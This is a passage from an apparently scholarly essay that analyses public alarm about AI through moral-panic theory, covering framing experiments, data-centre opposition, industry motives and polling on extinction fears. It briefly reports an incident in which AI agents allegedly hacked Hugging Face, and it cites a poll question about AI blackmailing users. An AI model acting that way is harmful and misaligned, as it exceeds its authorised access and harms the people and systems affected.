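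| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Head of an AI company | AI starting to speed up its own development | Outside evaluators inside companies, industry coordination on pace, global cooperation |

The demands did not grow steadily stronger. The first was specific and temporary, and the next was so general that almost anyone could support it. The call for a prohibition went furthest, but the company heads who had signed in 2023 did not sign it. Amodei's proposals were milder than a ban but more practical, and Anthropic committed itself to the first without waiting for its competitors. The signatories in 2023 had based their case mostly on what AI might become, while Amodei could point to something he believed had already begun.

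The beginning of this history fits Spector and Kitsuse's stages, with claims followed quickly by an official response. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a paper on how institutions assess extreme risks, describes discussions of AI's existential risk in the White House and Downing Street before the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The 2025 call for a prohibition can be read as a complaint that such responses had achieved too little, which would put it in the third stage. After that the scheme fits less well. In the scheme, claimants make demands of others, whereas Amodei was partly proposing rules for his own company. Companies may have their own reasons for proposing such rules, but those reasons do not determine whether the proposals are sound.

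### Competition for attention

A well-made claim can still fail because the public is occupied with other problems. Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk (1988), in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, treat public attention as a scarce resource. Claimants compete for it in public arenas, such as newspapers and legislatures, each with a limited "carrying capacity". A front page has room for a few stories and a parliamentary committee for a few hearings. The arenas are linked, so a newspaper investigation may prompt a hearing, which produces more news. Attention to a problem eventually stops growing because capacity is finite, rival problems compete for it, and campaigners struggle to keep their claims fresh and dramatic.

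This competition produces a hierarchy of problems. In Geels and Penna's (2015) summary, reproduced in the blog post *Celebrity status*, a few celebrity problems are at the top, some in the middle get limited attention sustained by professionals, activists and interest groups, and most are at the margins.

For years the fear of losing control of AI belonged at best in the middle group. Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), examined four activities of the community that kept it there: online forums and career advice, forecasting, technical research, and prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforced each other, and that members carried its ideas into technology companies, universities and policy organisations. The forums mattered because they required few resources. Maratea found in *The e-Rise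 and Fall of Social Problems* that blogs have a greater carrying capacity than older arenas and make claims-making more efficient. People could discuss a worry online every day even if it had no chance of reaching a front page.

A community of this kind can sustain concern about a problem but can't easily bring it to wide public attention. Scientists' warnings about global warming attracted little public attention until the summer of 1988, when people could connect them with extraordinary heat and drought. The release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022 seems to have had a similar effect on AI risk. Hoes and Gilardi date the debate's prominence from then, although the arguments are much older. Like the drought, ChatGPT made the long-range warnings easier for the public to imagine, though it did not prove them, and the people who had been repeating those warnings were ready with an explanation.

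### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

If attention is scarce, one problem may gain it at the expense of another. Critics of the extinction warnings have made this argument. In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue that talk of hypothetical catastrophe distracts from concrete harms and paralyses efforts to deal with them. They add that company leaders promote such talk because it makes their products seem powerful.

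The complaint also has the form of a claim. Its grounds are that doomsday stories absorb attention, its warrant is that people suffering now deserve priority, and its conclusion is that others should talk about something else. Hoes and Gilardi tested the grounds in 2024 with three online survey experiments on 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance and balanced the samples for political ideology and gender.

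The researchers assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

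As intended, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third studies. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first study they raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points, though the evidence for that increase was weak in the larger third study. In the third study, participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

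One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and with that many tests they should expect a few apparent effects by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.051, against 0.05). In the third study the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily be due to chance. That study had more participants, and each rated every statement instead of one from each category, so it deserves more weight.

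The finding has held up so far, at least for individuals. In *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a writer who takes existential risk seriously accepts the result and objects only to the phrase "sci-fi doom" in Hoes's announcement of it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) agrees that the experiments count against a simple distraction effect but points out that they did not test effects on funding, regulation or institutions' agendas. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can obscure documented harms.

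Institutions are also where Hilgartner and Bosk expected competition to occur. One person can worry about both extinction and biased software, and learning about one danger may well make the other more believable, but a committee with only one free afternoon has to choose between them. Five headlines on a single occasion also cannot show the effect of years of coverage. A test of competition within institutions would have to track hearings, research grants and regulators' staff time before and after extinction became a prominent subject, and compare them with what would otherwise have happened.

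Luccioni and LaCroix, who are among the critics, provide some evidence for such a test. They describe opposition to data centres as one of the most bipartisan issues of the 2026 American midterm elections, and they list cities, a US state and a country that have halted construction. Complaints about electricity and water therefore reached city councils and legislatures in the same years that warnings of extinction spread. The complaints might have got further without competition from those warnings, but their progress is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of extinction has paralysed action on present harms.

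### The analyst's own facts

In 1985, Steve Woolgar and Dorothy Pawluch raised the most serious objection to constructionism. They had noticed that studies of social problems often followed the same pattern. In a standard example, the sociologist observes that marijuana stayed the same while laws and opinions about it changed, and concludes that the change must be explained by the people who made claims about the drug, not by the drug itself. But the statement that the drug stayed the same is also a claim about the world, and the sociologist exempts it from the doubt applied to everyone else's claims. Woolgar and Pawluch called this "ontological gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to suit one party, because the analyst draws the line between what is and isn't open to doubt wherever the argument needs it.

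The exempted claim, that marijuana itself did not change, may also be wrong. Puddephatt (2021), in *The Constructionist as Claims-Maker*, suggests that marijuana probably did change, since growers raised its level of THC, the main intoxicating ingredient. Even Spector and Kitsuse had used the marijuana argument, against their own principles, and Schneider admits to the same mistake in his early work.

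This argument works especially badly for AI, because the technology was clearly changing while opinion changed. The pause letter appeared eight days after the release of GPT-4, a major new model. An analyst may still believe that the public reacted too strongly to GPT-4, or to the wrong features of it, but would need to know something about the model to show this.

Luccioni and LaCroix treat "AI" as a label without a clear meaning and the feared superintelligence as a "fictional" projection, and they explain belief in it by hype, confusion and corporate advantage. But they take the "real-world harms" of current systems as given. This distinction may be justified, because there is much better evidence for many of those harms than for extinction. However, it has to be justified by the evidence about each danger. Pointing out that people with interests promoted one danger isn't enough, because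 activists, academics and journalists, who also have interests, promoted the other. The *Nature* editorial contrasted narratives about existential risk with "actual risks", which assumes the point in dispute.

Strict constructionists reply by making no claims about conditions. Ibarra and Kitsuse replaced "putative condition" with "condition-category" to make clear that they were studying the terms people use, not the conditions those terms describe. Schneider compares this to a statistician setting aside questions of meaning, which limits the subject without denying that the rest of the world exists. The position is consistent, but a strict constructionist cannot call anything a moral panic in Goode and Ben-Yehuda's sense, because calling concern disproportionate means taking a view of the harm.

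Contextual constructionists such as Best accept that consequence. In a 1993 chapter called "But Seriously, Folks", Best argued that every researcher has to take some facts for granted, and that doing so openly lets sociologists explain more, including why some claims depart so far from the evidence. In his study of missing children, he could analyze the campaigners' rhetoric to show how they joined a rare crime to a huge number, but he needed a count of abductions to show that they had exaggerated. Puddephatt considers this more a practical decision than an answer to the philosophical difficulty, and notes that Woolgar and Pawluch had suggested that the inconsistency might be unavoidable. He would go further and have sociologists admit that they are claims-makers too, with the same duty to defend what they assert.

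The contextual position is more useful for AI, if analysts apply it to both sides. It lets them describe how the Center for AI Safety substituted signatures for evidence, and how a community of forecasters and researchers kept discussing the subject until ChatGPT appeared. Those facts may be a reason to examine the grounds more closely, but they do not show that the grounds are false, because people also organise, simplify and recruit famous supporters for true claims.

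The sociologist Stephen Pfohl argued in 1977, for example, that adults had beaten children for centuries, but that child abuse became a recognised problem only when groups such as paediatric radiologists took it up. Unlike family doctors, they had no close ties to the parents, and they had a professional interest in drawing attention to the problem. Puddephatt adds that the radiologists also had X-rays, which Pfohl's account leaves out. The images showed lasting injuries, whatever the radiologists stood to gain by pointing them out.

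## Who drives the alarm: the public, elites or interest groups

As the case of the radiologists shows, knowing who gains from an alarm cannot settle whether it is justified, but it can help explain why the alarm began when it did and why powerful people listened. Critcher summarises three explanations that Goode and Ben-Yehuda considered for where moral panics come from.

In the grassroots model, a panic grows out of anxieties that many ordinary people already have. Politicians and journalists may give those anxieties a target, but they could not create the alarm without them. In the elite-engineered model, a powerful group stirs up alarm about a problem it knows is exaggerated, to divert attention from its own failure to solve social problems. In the interest-group model, the alarm comes from the middle ranks of power and status, where campaigners and professionals feel moral issues most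 keenly. Goode and Ben-Yehuda, who give elites little weight, concluded that the most effective panics combine popular feeling with middle-class agitation.

Some sociologists would not apply the term "moral panic" to alarm that starts with the public. According to *The Idea of Moral Panic* (David, Rohloff and colleagues), Critcher wants to reserve it for episodes in which elites reinforce the existing order by scapegoating outsiders, while Cohen accepts that some panics challenge that order. Under Critcher's restriction, a residents' campaign against Google or Amazon could never be a moral panic, however wild its claims. That would settle by definition who drives a moral panic, so the wider usage is more helpful for AI.

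### Telling the explanations apart

Goode and Ben-Yehuda's own account of a drug scare, *The American Drug Panic of the 1980s* (1994), shows how hard it can be to choose between the models. It reports that in 1979, when American drug use was at its height, drugs were not among the problems that people most often named to the pollster Gallup as the country's most important. Use then fell through the 1980s while concern rose. In polls by the *New York Times* and CBS News, 2% of people named drugs as the top problem in April 1986, 13% in August 1986 and 64% in September 1989. By August 1990 the figure had fallen back to 10%.

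The sociologists Craig Reinarman and Harry Levine blamed the crack scare on the press, politicians and moral entrepreneurs, who they believed had concocted it to serve other purposes. A crusade against drugs let conservative politicians appear to care about poor neighbourhoods without spending much on them. *Crack in Context* (Reinarman and Levine, 1997) describes politicians challenging one another to take urine tests to prove their purity.

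The timing is consistent with their account, but also with other explanations. President Reagan began a series of speeches against drugs in June 1986, between the poll that found 2% and the one that found 13%. Two well-known young athletes died from cocaine that month, and crack, a potent form of cocaine that few Americans had heard of at the start of 1985, was spreading in some cities. A voter who became worried that summer could have been reacting to any of these.

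Better evidence of engineering came in September 1989, when President George H. W. Bush held up a bag of crack on television and said that agents had seized it in a park across the street from the White House. The *Washington Post* soon reported that agents had lured the dealer to the park so that the president could say this. The episode shows that officials staged a scene, but not that Bush privately thought crack was a minor problem, which the elite-engineered model requires.

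In their analysis of the mugging scare, Hall and his colleagues described police chiefs and judges as primary definers, the official sources whose account of an issue the media repeat. Journalists depended on these officials for news and put their statements into language familiar to readers. Journalists also presented their own indignation as public opinion, which officials could cite as a reason for harsher action. Coverage peaked in March 1973, when a court gave three Birmingham youths unusually long sentences for a vicious attack. The process is circular, because a severe sentence makes news and the coverage makes the next severe sentence look like a response to public demand. Hall and his colleagues thought the scare helped the state win support for a wider law and order campaign.

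In the encyclopedia entry *Moral panics*, Fillieule (2013) interprets them as claiming that the powerful create panics intentionally. But the circle can work without a plan. It is enough for a judge to sincerely believe that street robbery is soaring and for a reporter to quote him in good faith.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Grassroots anxiety | Worry appears in polls and local protests before leaders take it up | Worry rises only after speeches, heavy coverage or paid campaigns |
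| Elite engineering | Private records show that leaders thought the danger small while they publicised it | Leaders express the same fear in private, or give up something valuable because of it |
| Interest groups | Organised campaigners define the problem first, and concern is greatest where they are active | Concern spreads without them, or stays low despite years of campaigning |
| Hall's closed circle | News outlets repeat the official account, and officials cite the coverage as public demand | Official sources contradict one another, and their critics get regular coverage |

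### The neighbours of data centres

Opposition to data centres is the best place to look for grassroots alarm about AI, because many of the people who object live near one. Luccioni and LaCroix cite recent polls in which most Americans opposed building more data centres. San Francisco, the Canadian city of Hamilton, the state of New York and Thailand have temporarily halted construction, and protests against AI have spread through India, Britain and France. In Amsterdam, activists threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction.

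An opinion column in the Los Angeles Times, *The freak-out over AI data centers is creating a moral panic*, compares opposition to data centres to the 1980s scare over the game Dungeons & Dragons. Some of the claims it cites are extravagant. The technology correspondent of Steve Bannon's programme *War Room* likened data centres to the embryonic "neurons of the Antichrist". A Kentucky farmer who turned down $26 million for her land said, among other things, that low-frequency vibrations from data centres can raise cortisol, a stress hormone.

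The columnist also accepts that data centres use a lot of water, can push up electricity prices and are ugly. He is less convincing when he calls it "bonkers" that more people would rather live near a nuclear power plant or a steel factory. A steel factory can employ hundreds of local people, whereas a finished data centre needs few staff, so a town might reasonably prefer the factory. The farmer's reasoning about cortisol may be poor, but she gave up $26 million, so it is difficult to see her as being used by someone else. The columnist suspects that foreign governments may have encouraged the opposition, as he says they did with fracking for gas, but he offers no evidence for this suspicion.

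The behaviour of politicians supports a grassroots origin for the alarm. In November 2025 Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, boasted about a $40 billion investment by Google. In 2026, when he was up for re-election, he said that technology companies had failed to win over local communities and deserved the backlash. In Ohio, Jon Husted had supported tax breaks for data centres as lieutenant governor. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that Sherrod Brown, his opponent in the 2026 Senate race, ran an advertisement calling him the "face of data centers". It also describes a public that moved from cautious optimism to outright opposition. During the drug scare, presidents called for a crusade while concern was still rising. In the case of data centres, leading politicians had been promoting them, and at least one of them changed his position after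 voters objected.

Election results are limited evidence of public concern about data centres. In November 2025 Democrats won the governorships of Virginia and New Jersey and seats on the commission that regulates Georgia's electricity companies. *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win* (Goldman, 2025) gives data centres some of the credit, and Virginia's new governor, Abigail Spanberger, had campaigned on how much energy they use. But people choose a governor for many reasons, and a vote for Spanberger might have had nothing to do with data centres.

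Local referendums give more direct evidence of public concern. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* counted at least five, in California, Michigan, Nevada and Wisconsin. One was an initiative in Janesville, Wisconsin, scheduled for 3 November 2026. It would require the city to get voters' approval for any project costing more than $450 million on the undeveloped parts of an industrial site where a developer had proposed an $8 billion data centre campus (Ballotpedia, 2026). Support for the initiative would not necessarily show opposition to the data centre, because a resident could want voters to decide and then vote to approve it.

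It is also unclear how much of the opposition concerns AI. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, powered its Colossus 1 data centre with on-site gas turbines, and local people protested and went to court over the pollution. They would have had the same complaint whatever the computers were used for. On the other hand, Luccioni and LaCroix report that posters at protests have mixed killer robots and surveillance cameras with figures for chatbots' water use, and that vandals wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the walls of Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal. The *Los Angeles Times* columnist himself thinks it makes some sense for people who are anxious about AI and their jobs to take it out on data centres.

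If he is right, people have directed a general anxiety at a building they can see and a planning committee can refuse, as the grassroots model describes. A researcher could test this by asking people about two proposed sites that would use the same power, water and land, one for AI and one for ordinary business computing. If they object equally to both, anxiety about AI adds little to their opposition. Without such a comparison, there is a good case for a grassroots movement but a much weaker one for a grassroots panic, since people can organise against a real nuisance.

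### Luccioni and LaCroix's inverted panic

Warnings of catastrophe from AI companies need a different explanation from alarm raised by ordinary residents or outside campaigners. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the people giving these warnings are running an inverted moral panic. In Cohen's model, respectable people condemn somebody else's conduct, but Luccioni and LaCroix say the main people spreading this alarm are the chief executives, chief scientists and investors of the companies that make the product, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

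Some writers describe several ways in which AI companies benefit from alarm. Warnings that make a product seem powerful also raise its market value. Fear that China will build advanced AI first helps companies demand capital, subsidised energy and looser environmental rules. Fear of the product can lead to licences, limits based on computing power and expensive safety checks. Depending on their design, such rules may burden small companies and makers of freely available models more than the market leaders.

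Luccioni and LaCroix draw on Hall to explain how the alarm could distract from present harms. They argue that debate about a system escaping control turns conflicts over data and electricity into engineering problems for the companies' own experts. They cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and argue that talk of rogue agents made a company's security failure look like a quirk of the machine. In their view, promises of abundance and warnings of extinction support each other, because the promises justify building AI systems and the warnings justify investment in making them safer.

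In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, similarly accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. Sacks wanted lighter regulation, while Luccioni and LaCroix want companies held accountable, so the suspicion is not limited to one political side.

The Acid House record producers who courted outrage about Ecstasy offer a precedent. Garland puts them in a long tradition of selling music to the young by shocking their parents, from Elvis Presley to the Sex Pistols. The sociologists Angela McRobbie and Sarah Thornton (1995) described the producers' efforts and, as Hier (2002) notes, concluded that panic had become a goal and was no longer just an unintended result of how journalists work.

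The record producers show that alarm can sell a product to a particular audience. A teenager might buy a record because a newspaper had called it dangerous, but a hospital or a bank choosing an AI system has good reason to avoid one that its own maker cannot control. Investors may react differently, since they are buying a share in the technology's future power. Luccioni and LaCroix's argument is therefore more convincing about raising money than about winning customers. It would be stronger with evidence that companies issue more warnings shortly before funding rounds or product launches, or that investors respond to these warnings.

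The producers also weren't an elite diverting attention from its failures. Their plan depended on other people's outrage, whatever they themselves thought of Ecstasy. AI executives issue the warnings themselves, so it matters a great deal whether they believe them.

### Sincere belief and private gain

In 1983 the American economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that Baptists and bootleggers had both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists thought drinking was wrong, and the bootleggers wanted the shops closed so that people would buy from them. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied this idea to AI in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He called the fear of AI a moral panic and suggested that some chief executives were bootleggers hoping for protection from competitors. Andreessen's firm invests in AI, so he too had a financial stake in public opinion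 about it.

The same person can be both a Baptist, who sincerely believes in the danger, and a bootlegger, who benefits from the alarm. An executive may be frightened of AI and also notice that saying so impresses investors. Ben-Yehuda (1994), in *Sociology of Moral Panics*, argues from a drug scare in Israel in May 1982 that a good explanation of a moral panic has to combine moral belief with interest. Luccioni and LaCroix mostly present evidence of interest. Their claim that the industry actively cultivates and weaponises alarm also implies intention, and to show that they would need to know what executives think in private.

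The fear of losing control of machines is older than the AI industry. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about machines that pursue a purpose we did not really intend. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it told us how to keep it under control. None of them had an AI company to promote. Today's executives therefore did not invent the idea for marketing, although someone could still exploit it for that purpose.

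In private emails to Musk in 2015, Altman treated advanced AI as too dangerous to leave to Google. This is only weak evidence against deception, because Musk was already afraid of AI and Altman wanted his support.

Resignations are more persuasive, because people give something up when they resign. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Both men probably meant what they said, but their sincerity is only indirect evidence about the executives who stayed.

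When a company delays a product over safety fears, the amount it stands to lose can help show whether those fears are sincere. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive text in bulk. Critics called this a publicity stunt. OpenAI had nothing to sell at the time, so the delay cost it little, and it released the full model nine months later. Anthropic gave up more in 2022, when it trained the first version of Claude and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took the lead in a huge market. Anthropic's decision is hard to explain as marketing, since few people outside the company knew the model existed.

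The evidence from lobbying is less clear. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models, as Luccioni and LaCroix would predict. But in August 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have required safety measures for the largest models, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. A company that wanted regulation to hold back smaller competitors might have welcomed the bill, unless it expected the bill to hurt it more than them.

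A defender of the inverted panic could reply that companies want the prestige of building something dangerous without the cost of regulation, which may be true of some. But if support for regulation counts as evidence that a company wants to shut out competitors, and opposition counts as evidence that its warnings are empty, nothing the company does about regulation could count against the theory. The theory needs a prediction that could fail, such as that companies will support rules only when compliance costs their smaller competitors proportionately more.

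The elite-engineered model therefore remains unproven for AI companies. No private record described here shows an executive dismissing a danger that he advertised in public. Self-interest may still have shaped what executives believe. People who have spent years building a technology, and whose fortunes depend on its importance, will find it easy to believe that it is the most important in history, and they could be sincere but wrong.

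Hall's closed circle can form even when the people in it are sincere, and part of it is visible in AI news. Luccioni and LaCroix quote six alarming headlines, of which one attributes the warning to Altman, one to Anthropic and one to unnamed researchers. Reporters depend on such people because outsiders can't easily examine the most advanced systems. But the circle is far from closed. Hall's police chiefs and judges described mugging in almost identical terms, while AI experts disagree in public. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has dismissed the fear of extinction for years, and newspapers regularly quote him. The mugging scare also led to longer sentences for offenders, whereas Luccioni and LaCroix complain that no regulation yet holds AI companies accountable for the harm their models do.

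### Funders, artists and campaign money

The organised groups that Goode and Ben-Yehuda thought so important fall between the chief executives and the neighbours of data centres. Fillieule explains that Goode and Ben-Yehuda distinguished social movements from lobbies. A movement consists mainly of outsiders who have no direct access to lawmakers and must win media attention, often by presenting the worst cases as typical. The AI safety organisations began as outsiders, but with rich supporters. In 2022, Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly from the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, awarded the Center for AI Safety about $5 million. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum network, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million.

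With sums like these, campaigners could hire staff, organise open letters and be ready when journalists became interested. The interest-group model explains that readiness well, but it is less able to explain when the public became concerned, because philanthropists had been paying for work on AI risk for years before ChatGPT brought the subject wide attention. The funders also had financial ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then still a non-profit laboratory, $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

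Unions and artists have a more obvious interest, and they state it openly. The Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won better pay and limits on how film and television studios use AI. Luccioni and LaCroix cite a 2026 study in which 99% of the visual artists polled disliked AI and 85% refused to use it. Freelance costume designers, animators and illustrators report that their work has shrunk or disappeared. An illustrator who says that AI is taking her commissions has a stake in the claim, but she can also compare the number she gets now with the number she used to get.

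Employers have also contributed to the alarm about jobs. Luccioni and LaCroix report that American employers cited AI as the reason for more than 100,000 job cuts in 2026. They suspect that many companies use AI as a justification, since productivity gains remain unproven. An executive who has overhired may prefer to tell shareholders that he is adopting new technology. If so, some of the fear of losing jobs to AI comes from employers who exaggerate what it can do, perhaps without meaning to frighten anyone. This is closer to Luccioni and LaCroix's inverted panic than most warnings of extinction are, because the employers gain directly from the exaggeration and an investigator could check it against their staffing and output.

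Campaign money now comes from both sides. In August 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a network of political action committees called Leading the Future, which favours light regulation, was starting with more than $100 million. Its backers included Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

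Neither sum shows what voters believed before the advertising began. Together, though, they make it hard to argue that a single elite engineers alarm about AI, since the president of one leading company was paying to resist regulation while another leading company was paying to promote it. Anthropic could have given the money out of fear, out of a wish for rules that suit it, or both. The amount doesn't show which, but the details of the rules Anthropic supports might, especially if they would restrict the company as tightly as its competitors.

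## How widespread and how agreed the concern is

Campaign donations show what a few rich people and companies want from politicians, but not how many people are worried about AI or whether they share the same worry. Goode and Ben-Yehuda would look for concern in opinion polls, media coverage and lobbying, which can conflict. Heavy coverage shows what editors think their readers want, and lobbying shows what organised groups will pay for. Leading the Future's $100 million is a sign of concern, but its backers are concerned about regulation. Pollsters ask ordinary people directly, although the answers depend a good deal on how the question is asked.

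Consensus, a separate criterion, is harder to establish. Because a panic can be confined to one city or sector, Goode and Ben-Yehuda require only that a sizeable segment of society agree about the threat, and they set no threshold. In a September 2026 poll, 17% of Americans said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, which would be more than 40 million adults. Analysts could disagree about whether this group is a sizeable segment or a fringe, and the theory offers no way to decide. Finding out what people agree on is more informative.

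### What the 63% said

The 17% comes from a poll that Public First, a London research firm, conducted for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, days after Amodei called for a slower pace. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary: "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day." That figure combines three answers listed in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Of 2,064 adults questioned online, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate risk.

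"Could" is a poor summary of these answers. People who see a very low risk also think that AI could destroy humanity, so taken literally, the figure should be higher than 63%. Public First asked the same questions in France, where only 6.3% ruled out any danger, according to Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité*. But it would be badly misleading to treat the 63% as people who expect catastrophe, because "moderate risk" has no number attached. Someone who puts the chance at 2% or at 40% could choose that answer. Without the moderate group, the American figure falls to 37%.

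The answers also don't show how people imagine the destruction happening. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models harming people on their own. Still, some of Politico's 63% were probably thinking of a terrorist or a hostile government, so the figure doesn't measure how many people fear losing control of AI.

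### How far the wording moves the result

The Quinnipiac pollsters also asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Of those who answered, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, 73% in all. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a far lower number from a poll of 3,008 registered voters a few months earlier, in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI.

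These results differ by 46 points but don't contradict each other. "Likely" suggests a chance of more than half, whereas people can be concerned about something they think will probably never happen, just as they buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. A real change in opinion may also explain part of the gap, because The Argument's poll ended on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and the September warnings.

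Questions about halting development allow a cleaner comparison because three pollsters asked them within the same month. Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from two progressive lawmakers that would pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Public First asked people to choose between pausing to reduce the risks and continuing for the benefits, and 48% chose to pause while 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down.

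Support for a halt was therefore 68%, 48% or 30%, depending mainly on the other options offered, so campaigners and companies can both cite accurate figures that suit them. The samples also differed, but not enough to explain the gap. Many people seem to accept a pause if the alternative is to carry on as before, but prefer something milder if they can choose it. CBS News likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

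Identical percentages can also reflect different opinions. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), commissioned by an advocacy group, asked whether in the next few years AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous", such as developing biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users. In September 2025, 63% answered yes, 17% answered no and 20% were unsure. Politico reported the same 63% a year later, but for a much stronger claim. Someone could easily answer yes to the Demand Progress question while thinking that human extinction is absurd.

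### Agreeing that a danger exists and ranking it

People can believe in a danger without giving it much importance, which pollsters call salience. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters, did not name AI. By comparison, 64% of Americans named drugs as the country's top problem in 1989, at the height of the crack scare.

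Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger remains theoretical to voters who don't see AI affecting their own lives. Jain compares the issue with abortion. Polls showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended that right in 2022. If Jain is right, concern about AI is shallow now but could deepen very quickly after a disaster.

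A less charitable explanation is that some people who tell pollsters humanity is likely to go extinct don't firmly believe it, and say it because doing so has no consequences for them. People's behaviour offers a partial check on this. In a September 2026 Opinium poll, described in LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*, almost one in four British adults said that warnings about AI had led them to stop using it or use it less, though the great majority of them had only cut down. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of Britons still use AI every week.

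This looks like mild concern, but it is only weak evidence that people are insincere. One person giving up a chatbot does nothing to prevent extinction, so even someone who is terrified might keep using it. People's reports of their own behaviour are also unreliable, particularly when the question includes the reason for the change.

People are less ambivalent about everyday harms. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) describes a Fox News poll in which 63% of American voters thought AI hurt privacy and 13% thought it helped. For job creation the split was 56% to 21%, and for the national economy 42% to 27%. Someone whose employer already uses AI to screen job applications can base their worry on something that is already happening.

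### Six countries

Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results, gives a margin of error of 2.2 points for each country. Across the six countries, 55% to 65% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, while 22% to 33% saw a very low risk or none. Clubic notes that the Germans and Spanish were clearly less worried than the rest. On average, 12% thought destruction was almost certain, compared with 17% of Americans.

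Opinion on a pause varied even less. Support was highest in Britain, at 51%, and lowest in Germany, at 45%, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. Opinion differed more on whether to accept falling behind other countries in exchange for safer and more responsible AI. About 53% of Britons and Canadians would accept this, while the French were almost evenly split, with 42.6% willing and 40.2% opposed. Among the French, 50.3% of men but only 31% of women wanted to keep up even if that meant taking risks.

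Digi24, a Romanian broadcaster, describes the poll results as a panic that began in Silicon Valley and spread through the West. That could explain why answers were similar across the six countries, since people in all of them had been reading about the same warnings from the same American companies. The answers could equally be similar because people in similar economies use similar products and reach similar conclusions. The poll covered only rich Western countries, so it cannot show whether people in China or India share the concern.

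### Which concerns divide the parties

American commentators were struck by how little the Politico results differed between left and right. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* saw little difference between Republicans and Democrats on either extinction or data centres, and argued that these were two separate kinds of opposition rather than one general hostility. The full set of answers is less uniform. Public First, which sorted respondents by their 2024 presidential vote, found that 17% on each side thought destruction almost certain, but 26% on the left saw a significant risk, compared with 17% on the right.

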